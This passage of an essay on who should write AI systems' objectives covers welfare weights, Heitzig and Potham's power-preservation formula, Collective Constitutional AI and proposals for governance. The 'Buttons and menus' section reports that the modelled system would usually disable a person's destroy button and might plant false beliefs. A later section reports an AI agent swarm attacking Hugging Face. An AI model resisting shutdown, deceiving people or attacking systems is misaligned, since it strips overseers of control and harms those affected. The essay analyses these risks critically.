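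|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann all the bread, Ben all the wine | 2 loaves | 1/3 | 6 loaves, 3 bottles | 6 loaves, 9 bottles |
| Half of each good each | 1.67 loaves | 1/2 | 8 loaves, 4.8 bottles | 4 loaves, 7.2 bottles |

A planner who maximised ⅓ of Ann's utility plus ⅔ of Ben's would choose the first outcome. There, an extra loaf adds 1/36 to the weighted total whichever of them gets it, and an extra bottle adds 1/18, so the planner can't raise the total by moving goods between them. With weights of ½ each, the planner would choose the second outcome. In this example, each person's weight is their share of the wealth.

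In general, a trader's weight is 1 divided by the utility she gets from an extra pound. Richer people usually get less from an extra pound, so their weights are higher. The two effects cancel, so a pound adds the same amount to the weighted total whoever receives it, as in a cost-benefit analysis without income weights. Under the same conditions, any Pareto-efficient bargain also maximises some weighted sum, so haggling instead of trading at market prices doesn't avoid the result.

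A defender of bargaining can reply that these weights only describe the outcome. Nobody chose them, used them or had to agree to them, and they don't measure how much Ben matters, since multiplying his utilities by ten would divide his weight by ten. They also differ from a planner's formula in that no official can change them by editing a number in a manual. But Ann's weight rose from a third to a half because her property changed, and legislatures and courts write the laws on property, inheritance and where trucks may drive. These laws play much the same role as Barone's γ, the share of income that his community had to set. Bargaining can disperse control over actions and information very widely, but it gives people influence over the result roughly in proportion to what they own.

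### What the welfare theorems assume about agents

Economists usually defend markets with two theorems. The *first welfare theorem* states that a competitive market leaves no room for a Pareto improvement if everything that affects people's welfare has a price. The *second welfare theorem* states that, under further conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. Someone who preferred the second row of the table to the first could therefore move some bread and wine between Ann and Ben before they trade, without telling either what to consume.

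Both theorems assume that it is already settled who counts, and that people choose for themselves. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the first theorem for a market that includes AI systems. Before trading starts, somebody must classify each system as a tool, a delegate acting for someone else, or an entity whose own welfare counts. An outcome that is efficient under one classification may not be efficient under another, and trading can't determine which classification to use.

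Delegates matter most for Krier's proposal. Perrier proves that if a delegate's estimate of its owner's welfare is never off by more than a given amount, the owner loses at most twice that amount. Suppose Ann would get 10 from one flat and 5 from another, but her agent estimates 7 and 8. Each estimate is off by 3, so the agent picks the second flat and Ann loses 5, which is within the limit of 6. Even if the market for flats clears, the welfare theorem no longer shows that Ann's choice was efficient unless something such as liability or an audit corrects the agent.

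The harm from manipulation is harder to price. If a developer's agent persuades homeowners that they never cared about their view, they will sell it for little, and the price will reflect preferences that the developer created. Perrier accepts that misaligned agents, manipulation and fraud are familiar market failures, but he expects AI to make them more common and larger in scale.

Perrier's second paper (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, gives seven conditions that the usual proof of the second theorem needs in such an economy. One concerns rights that no amount of goods can replace. If no payment would make up for letting a company read everything Ann's agent knows about her, redistributing money can't secure her privacy, so an institution has to assign and enforce the right directly. Another concerns AI systems whose choices fit different sets of preferences in different settings. If such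 a system's welfare counts, an institution also needs a rule for which preferences to use.

The conditions are necessary for one method of proof, and Perrier doesn't rule out other methods. The conditions also leave most decisions to the traders. A government that decides who counts, which rights are not for sale and what people own at the start dictates much less than one that writes a complete welfare function, but all three decisions affect whose interests prevail.

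### Measuring what a person can do

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) keeps a stated objective but replaces welfare with power, meaning a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. This idea of power comes partly from Sen's capability approach. The AI system needs a model of how the world works and a model of how people would behave if they had each possible goal, but it doesn't try to learn what anyone wants.

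For every possible goal, the system estimates C, the chance that the person would attain it if she tried, reduced a little for each step of delay. Her power in bits is then

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …).

If Ann can be sure of attaining any one of four goals, her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If Ben can be sure of one goal and has an even chance of attaining each of four others, his power is log₂(1 + 4 × (½)²) = 1 bit. Squaring the chances gives reliable options more weight. The exponent could be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice.

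This measure works well in the case of Dina, who couldn't read and didn't want the government's evening classes. The offer increases her power even if she never attends, because she could now achieve goals that require reading. Officials don't have to decide whether she is badly off or ought to go. The measure also gives the system no direct reason to push Sen's Prude to read a book, because it counts what he can do, not which outcome he and Lewd would both prefer.

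### Adding up power

The system still has to compare one person's power with another's. Heitzig and Potham list conditions that the group total should meet, and show that these lead to

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)),

where ξ is a positive number that the designer chooses.

The familiar conditions require the total to depend only on individuals' power, treat everyone alike and rise when anyone gains power. A person whose power is the same in two outcomes also can't affect how those outcomes compare. Together, these conditions let the system score each person separately and add up the scores.

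A less familiar condition is that the ranking of outcomes shouldn't change if everybody's goals take equally longer to attain, since everyone then loses the same number of bits. Only linear and exponential scores have this property. Heitzig and Potham also require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, which rules out linear scores, and that adding an all-powerful person to the group changes nothing. This leaves the score −2^(−ξI), which rises steeply when a weak person gains power and hardly at all when a strong one does. A last condition fixes the logarithm in front.

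None of these conditions determines the value of ξ. Suppose the numbers in the earlier example were bits of power, so that the three people have 10, 10 and 1 under X, 9, 6 and 4 under Y, and 5 each under Z.

| ξ | P under X | P under Y | P under Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −1.08 | X |
| 1 | 0.99 | 3.64 | 3.42 | Y |
| 2 | 2.00 | 7.91 | 8.42 | Z |

The sum, the product and the minimum of utilities favoured the same three outcomes in the same order. Replacing welfare with power has therefore not removed the old disagreement about inequality, which is now settled by a single number.

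That number also determines how well the system protects individuals. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k others who also start with one bit of power can justify taking away one person's last bit, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. A ξ of 3 therefore protects one person against the interests of seven others. Protecting one person against 999 others, as in the group of a thousand, takes a ξ of about 10. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

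Three more numbers set the weight the system gives to the future, to swings in power over time and to uncertainty. The system favours actions that score well but does not always choose the highest-scoring one, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

### Buttons and menus

Heitzig and Potham work out what such a system would do in simple cases. It would limit the number of options it offers a person, because people make mistakes. If she is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular one, the best menu has about 19 options. If she gives a wrong order 10% of the time and delay does her little harm, the system would ask her to confirm once before obeying. It would also make binding promises, since people can plan better when they know how it will respond. When dividing money between two people whose power rises in proportion to their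 money, it would give them equal shares.

Other results are less welcome. In one case, a person has one button that pauses the system, removing its help for a while, and another that destroys it, removing its help for good. For most settings of the model, the system leaves the pause button working unless the person seems too likely to use either button or depends too much on its help. But it usually disables the destroy button. The system might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate, and its research could increase its own power more than theirs.

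The destroy button matters for who controls changes to the formula. Someone who concluded that the formula was wrong might need the button, and the system would judge her request by that same formula. Heitzig and Potham reply that such behaviour occurs only when it increases people's total power, so it isn't clearly undesirable. That is a reasonable answer if their measure of power is right, but they expect the measure to miss things. They suggest making the system assume that it might one day malfunction, which would discourage it from letting people become too dependent on its help.

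### Whose goals go on the list

The formula gives every possible goal the same weight, so the result depends on how finely the designer divides goals. Suppose Ann can choose whether to emigrate and can paint her kitchen in any of eight colours. If each combination is a separate goal, she has 16 goals she can be certain of reaching, or 4 bits. If the system took away her freedom to leave but offered her 32 colours, she would have 5 bits. Most people would say she had become less free, and to make the formula agree, a designer would have to merge the shades of paint or divide the goals that depend on living abroad more finely.

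Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from the general data about human goals that language models contain, and they mention a version that doesn't need a separate list. They warn that a convenient but inaccurate list could lead to wishful thinking, and that deciding who counts as human will become difficult on a large scale. Their results so far are proofs and informal predictions about simple situations, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

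The best defence of empowerment is that it leaves the objective's designer less to dictate. The designer doesn't have to decide whether Ann's piano lessons matter more than her neighbour's allotment, or predict what either of them will want in ten years. If the designer misjudges what makes life good, people can still use their power to live differently, which is much harder when a system has organised everything around somebody else's idea of happiness. This is a strong reason to prefer power to welfare when people's aims are uncertain. The designer still controls the objective by choosing ξ, the list of goals, and which people count, though the objective is less intrusive.

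### OpenAI's version

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published a statement that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in charge of the future. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote the statement, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The statement doesn't define empowerment, give a formula for it, or explain how to weigh one person's power against another's. An AI system that followed only the instruction to "maximize human empowerment" could choose any of several different actions.

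The second half addresses the problem of the destroy button. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, which suggests that control comes first when the two aims conflict. It proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. It suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. This would help regulators enforce a limit on AI, but it doesn't measure how much power anybody has.

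The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that four days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained that some unnamed AI leaders repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. OpenAI can point to some sacrifices. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and it has now published its perplexity figures despite their commercial value. These actions concern safety and control, and they don't show what maximising empowerment would change in a product.

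OpenAI could fairly reply that this is a statement of purpose and that a company shouldn't settle the details alone. Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, and the statement leaves it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. A formula with ξ already set would make part of that decision in advance. But OpenAI's engineers have to train models in the meantime, and whenever giving one group more power leaves another with less, they will have to choose between the groups without a published rule.

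## Who should write the objective: companies, publics and states

A formula cannot give OpenAI's engineers the authority to decide whose power matters most when people's interests conflict. Some writers want companies to consult the public, others want democratic bodies to set the objective themselves, and a few would let AI systems take over part of government.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

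In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by *Constitutional AI*, in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate a list of principles more easily than thousands of raters' choices.

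*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 people for the exercise, matching the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The company's data didn't allow matching by race. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people whom chatbots would later affect.

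The participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people can agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. They started with 21 example statements, seven of which the researchers had based on Anthropic's own constitution. After casting 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They removed, for example, a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

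Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement the score

G = share of the first group who agree × share of the second group who agree.

This is the product rule again, applied to groups instead of individuals. Suppose 97% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 86% of each group agree with another. The first statement has more support overall, at 87%, but it scores 0.68 and the second scores 0.74. The 87% is based on the published group sizes of 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would get in.

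*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process is a kind of majority rule. The cut-off was stricter than a simple majority, because a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group even if the other group was unanimous. But the score protects only minorities that the software detects as groups. If blind people make up a small part of both groups and all of them object to a statement, it can still pass easily. The cut-off is also harder to meet when there are more groups. A statement with 86% support in each of two groups would pass, but with the same support in each of three groups it would score 0.64 and fail.

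### What the public's version changed

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid. Anthropic had drawn on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the participants seem to have come up with most of their principles themselves.

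Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings are based on people's comparisons of the models' answers and use a scale like the one for ranking chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the second model about 53% of the time. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the paper labels the same scores "harmfulness" in one place, which would reverse the result.

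The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. It also more often answered controversial questions that evidence can settle. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, it declined to answer more often, and its answers were two or three percentage points less similar to the opinions of every American political group.

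These results show that a public constitution can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the participants wanted, because Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely it followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) said that nobody had yet investigated how far models trained with Constitutional AI follow particular principles in their constitutions.

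The participants also didn't decide how to resolve conflicts between principles, such as friendliness and objectivity. Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model, and acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input. The researchers themselves made one decision about weighting when they merged repeated ideas in the public's version. Anthropic's text repeats some ideas (the word "harmless" appears six times), which could give those ideas more influence in training.

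### A vote without power

Critics object that Anthropic kept the right to decide whether and how to use the rules that Americans chose by voting on Polis. The voters knew that researchers would use the rules to train a chatbot, but they could not make Anthropic adopt them in its products. In Koster and colleagues' game, by contrast, the players' votes affected which rule applied in later rounds.

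In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic calls the exercise an experiment to explore how democratic processes can influence AI development. It never described the exercise as a transfer of power. Promising to adopt a constitution before anyone knew whether a model trained on it would work would have been rash. But the resulting model performed about as well as the one trained on Anthropic's text, so a company would now find it harder to refuse on the grounds that its model would perform worse.

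Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept the principle behind the objection. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that he is "deeply uncomfortable" about leaving decisions on AI to a handful of companies and individuals. That is a reason to expect more consultation, but the public can't rely on it because he could change his mind or leave.

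### Kasy's case for democratic control

The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks better consultation by companies would not be enough. In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) starts from the premise that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective, such as clicks on adverts or a new employee's contribution to profit. People have many conflicting objectives, so the system almost always produces winners and losers. To judge the system, society has to decide how much each person's gain or loss counts.

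Economists usually choose how much weight to give each person's welfare, then find the best policy. Kasy also describes working backwards, from a decision to the weights that would justify it. Suppose a social network redesigns its feed, making its owners £3 million a year better off and its users £5 million worse off. A planner would approve the redesign only if a pound for the owners counted at least 1.67 times as much as a pound for the users. Kasy suggests reading such weights as a measure of power, because they indicate "whose interests are represented by the powers that be".

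Rules against discrimination may not change these weights. Many fairness tests check whether a system treats equally deserving people alike, but leave the system's owner to define who is deserving. One test, for instance, requires the people hired from two groups to be equally productive on average. If a firm can perfectly predict who will be productive enough to be worth hiring, and hires exactly those people, it is following its own objective and can still pass this test while hiring 60% of one group and 5% of the other.

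Kasy doubts that ethical managers can solve the problem, because a profit-maximising company will do good only when that is compatible with profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers contrary evidence, writing that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. But he also says that responsible practices attract staff, which pushes rivals to copy them. That is a good result, though it is also what Kasy expects from companies, since these practices help them compete.

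Kasy therefore looks to outside pressure from strikes, boycotts, journalism, taxes, lawsuits and legislation. He wants democratic control over the objectives and over the "means of prediction", chiefly data and computing infrastructure. He thinks the people a system affects should have a particular say, at many levels of society as well as in national elections. He also values self-determination for its own sake, which gives him a reason to want public control even if a company would have chosen the same objective.

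This is a strong argument that choosing an objective is political, but it is less clear how a democratic body would choose one. A hiring system affects applicants, current staff, customers and the town where the firm pays taxes, and each group could claim the largest say. If the groups disagree, they face the difficulties that Hayek and Arrow described. An elected body can at least settle such questions one at a time, as welfare states have done.

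### Should AI systems govern?

In November 2026 the argument turned to whether humans should write the objective at all. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), described a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's unnamed sources said some Anthropic employees believe humans will and should hand authority to AI safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this. Meta's top AI executive, Alexandr Wang, had already rejected any transfer of control over society.

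Some people who work on AI safety defend handing part of government to AI, though they reject the view that AI should replace humanity. They argue that a state is valuable for the services it provides, such as public order, redistribution and coordination. If aligned AI could provide these better, they see no more loss in using it than in having a machine sort the post. The mildest version would make military AI systems loyal to democracy instead of to whoever holds office. A bolder version would let an AI system stand for president. In another, each citizen would have an AI delegate that votes on laws as she would if she had time to study them, and she could overrule it.

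The comparison with a service works best where people agree on what good service means. We can check whether a letter reached the right address, but there is no such test for redistribution. An AI legislature would need something like Circular A-4's income weights, and honesty and intelligence wouldn't be enough for it to decide how large to make them. A defender can reply that human legislators face the same problem and often handle it badly.

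Amodei rejected government by AI in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length. Supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but argues that even if it were true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks the same argument applies to AI. This is a good answer to anyone who would impose an AI ruler because it governs well, but it is weaker against an AI that voters choose and can remove, since choosing it would itself be an act of self-determination.

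Amodei also separates governing from doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry is finding the two increasingly difficult to keep apart. For example, Amodei has suggested that AI could help citizens by aggregating their opinions and finding common ground, while humans continue to make the political decisions. But if three groups of citizens have preferences like those in Condorcet's cycle, the system has to use some rule to combine them, and different rules can favour different options. Citizens could therefore lose much of their influence over what reaches the ballot, even if they keep the final vote.

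### Why rulers have needed people

Dean Ball, who leads a research team at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, is more worried about what happens to elections when rulers no longer depend on people. In an essay launching the team's blog, Ball argues that governments have always needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to administer the state, and workers to pay taxes. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, a government can't function. Autonomous weapons, automated offices and tax revenue from data centres could remove that dependence. People might then still vote for representatives but have little or no say.

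This is a stronger point than the usual warning about dictators because it applies to any written guarantee. A public constitution for AI is useful only if somebody can make the company or government follow it, and in the past people could often do that by withdrawing their labour. Automation could also weaken the strikes that Kasy relies on. But Ball is describing a possible future, and a state that needed human engineers to run its data centres would still need their cooperation, though perhaps not most people's.

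The defenders of a partial handover start from the same observation, and propose building AI soldiers that would refuse to take part in a coup. Amodei comes close to this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures, and suggests that they could have an off switch under judicial control, or that developers could train them to seek out and obey legitimate authority. Amodei calls handing government to AI a terrible idea, but a weapon trained in this way would hold a small piece of governing power, because it would have to decide which order was legitimate if a president and a court gave opposite ones.

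Ball prefers to set powerful actors against one another so that none can dominate. He doesn't want to disperse power as widely as possible, because a world where any individual could easily harm millions of people would also be badly balanced. He would limit collective action to a small class of serious risks and keep it as modest as possible. Any action by an AI system that could injure bystanders or damage their property should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

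### Many AIs or one

The technologist Ramez Naam wants power spread more widely than Ball does. He contrasts a "Singleton" world, where one extremely powerful AI keeps everyone safe, with a "Plural" world, where almost everybody has access to many different AIs. In the interview *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) says that competition between several companies makes monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reduce the risk further. He also wants developers to use one another's AIs as checks.

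Naam argues mainly from history that plural societies have done most for freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He considers fears of runaway AI largely hypothetical and puts the burden of proof on those who want tight control. A reader replied that a wide variety of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons wouldn't make anyone safer. Naam thinks AI is more like the printing press than nuclear weapons, but he would reconsider if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction.

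That risk has looked less hypothetical since July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the damage minimal, but he fears that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Ball cites the incident as a reason not to treat decentralisation as a cure-all. But the agents came from one company, so the attack also supports Naam's proposal that developers check one another's systems.

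Many AIs can have the same objective. Competing companies might all train their models to keep users' attention, and a thousand separate agents can share one welfare function. Naam's case is therefore better as an argument against a single owner than as a way to decide what AI should aim for.

### Checks on companies and governments

Amodei thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes mandatory third-party testing of the largest models, similar to the technical tests aircraft must pass. Qualified testers would check for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. He adds that companies need more internal separation of power, citing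 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body designed to hold the company to its mission.

Internationally, he wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries and coordinates safety rules. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so no one government could set the rules for all the others. However, people in countries outside the coalition would be affected by its AI without having a vote in it.

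In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and he called on governments to require the same of its rivals. By November he was also proposing legal limits on how fast AI could improve itself.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position. That is a reason for someone else to write the rules, though it doesn't show that Amodei's proposals are bad.

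### Rejecting, amending and leaving

The proposals differ in whether people who dislike an objective could reject it before it takes effect, amend it later, or leave for a system with a different one.

| Who sets the objective | Can people reject it? | Can they amend it? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that consults the public | No | Only if the company asks them again | Customers can |
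| Democratic bodies | By majority | By majority | With difficulty |
| An AI that voters elect | At the first election | If it respects later elections | By emigrating |
| The makers of many competing AIs | Users can | Users of open models can | Users can |
| Several powers in balance | If they keep enough leverage | If they keep enough leverage | If they have their own AI tools |
| A company under government safety checks | Governments can, on safety grounds | No | Customers can |

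Being able to switch AI providers protects customers much better than it protects other people. If a landlord uses an AI system to choose tenants, an applicant can't escape its objective by using a different chatbot at home. This is the weakest point in Naam's proposal, because competition pushes AI companies to satisfy the landlord, who pays for the system. Democratic control does more for the applicant, who can vote for a law that changes the objective even if the landlord objects.

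Democratic control gives the least protection to people who are outvoted. If one public authority controlled most of the data and computing power, a minority that disliked its objective would have no alternative. Control at many levels, which Kasy prefers, would reduce this danger because a city or a workplace could choose a different objective from the national government's, but only if it had its own computers.

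The most serious flaw in an elected AI government is that voters might be unable to change or remove it. They could remove it only if the police and civil service obeyed the election result, and by then those might be AI systems too. Its supporters would have to show in advance that it would give up power, and one successful term would be poor evidence of that.

Ball hasn't said how much power each actor should have, so it is hard to judge his balance against any of the three tests. Calling one distribution the right balance also requires judging whose power matters and how much, which is close to writing an objective.

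Amodei's proposals are strongest on the power to reject a model, since a government could keep a dangerous one off the market. But the four risks don't cover a model that gives too little weight to poor people's interests, or one that follows a constitution most of the public would have voted down. Someone who objected to such a model could switch to a competitor's, but the company that made it would still decide whether to change it.
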